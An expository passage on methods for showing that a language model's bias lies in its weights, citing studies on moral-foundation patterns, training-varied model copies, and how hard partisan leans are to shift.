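The cause must also lie in the model's weights, which training produces, and not in the instructions or settings. Looking inside the model can help show whether it does. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven base models already had internal patterns corresponding to five kinds of moral concern, which later training altered. But a model can recognize an appeal to loyalty or authority without favoring it, so these patterns don't amount to a bias.

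Changing the training while keeping the test the same gives stronger evidence. In the experiment by Dierking and colleagues, copies of one model answered the same questions differently after different training, so the difference must come from their weights. This also shows that an inherent bias can be present in one version of a model and absent from the next, and that it needn't be common to all language models.

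Two models with the same default lean can also differ in how hard it is to shift. Liu and colleagues compared models that all ended up favoring Republican answers. Trying to override the lean while the model was answering changed 2 percent of answers in models that had leaned that way since the first stage of training, and 10 percent in models that had been neutral after that stage. The default scores alone would not have shown this difference, so a researcher who calls a bias inherent should also report how hard it is to shift.
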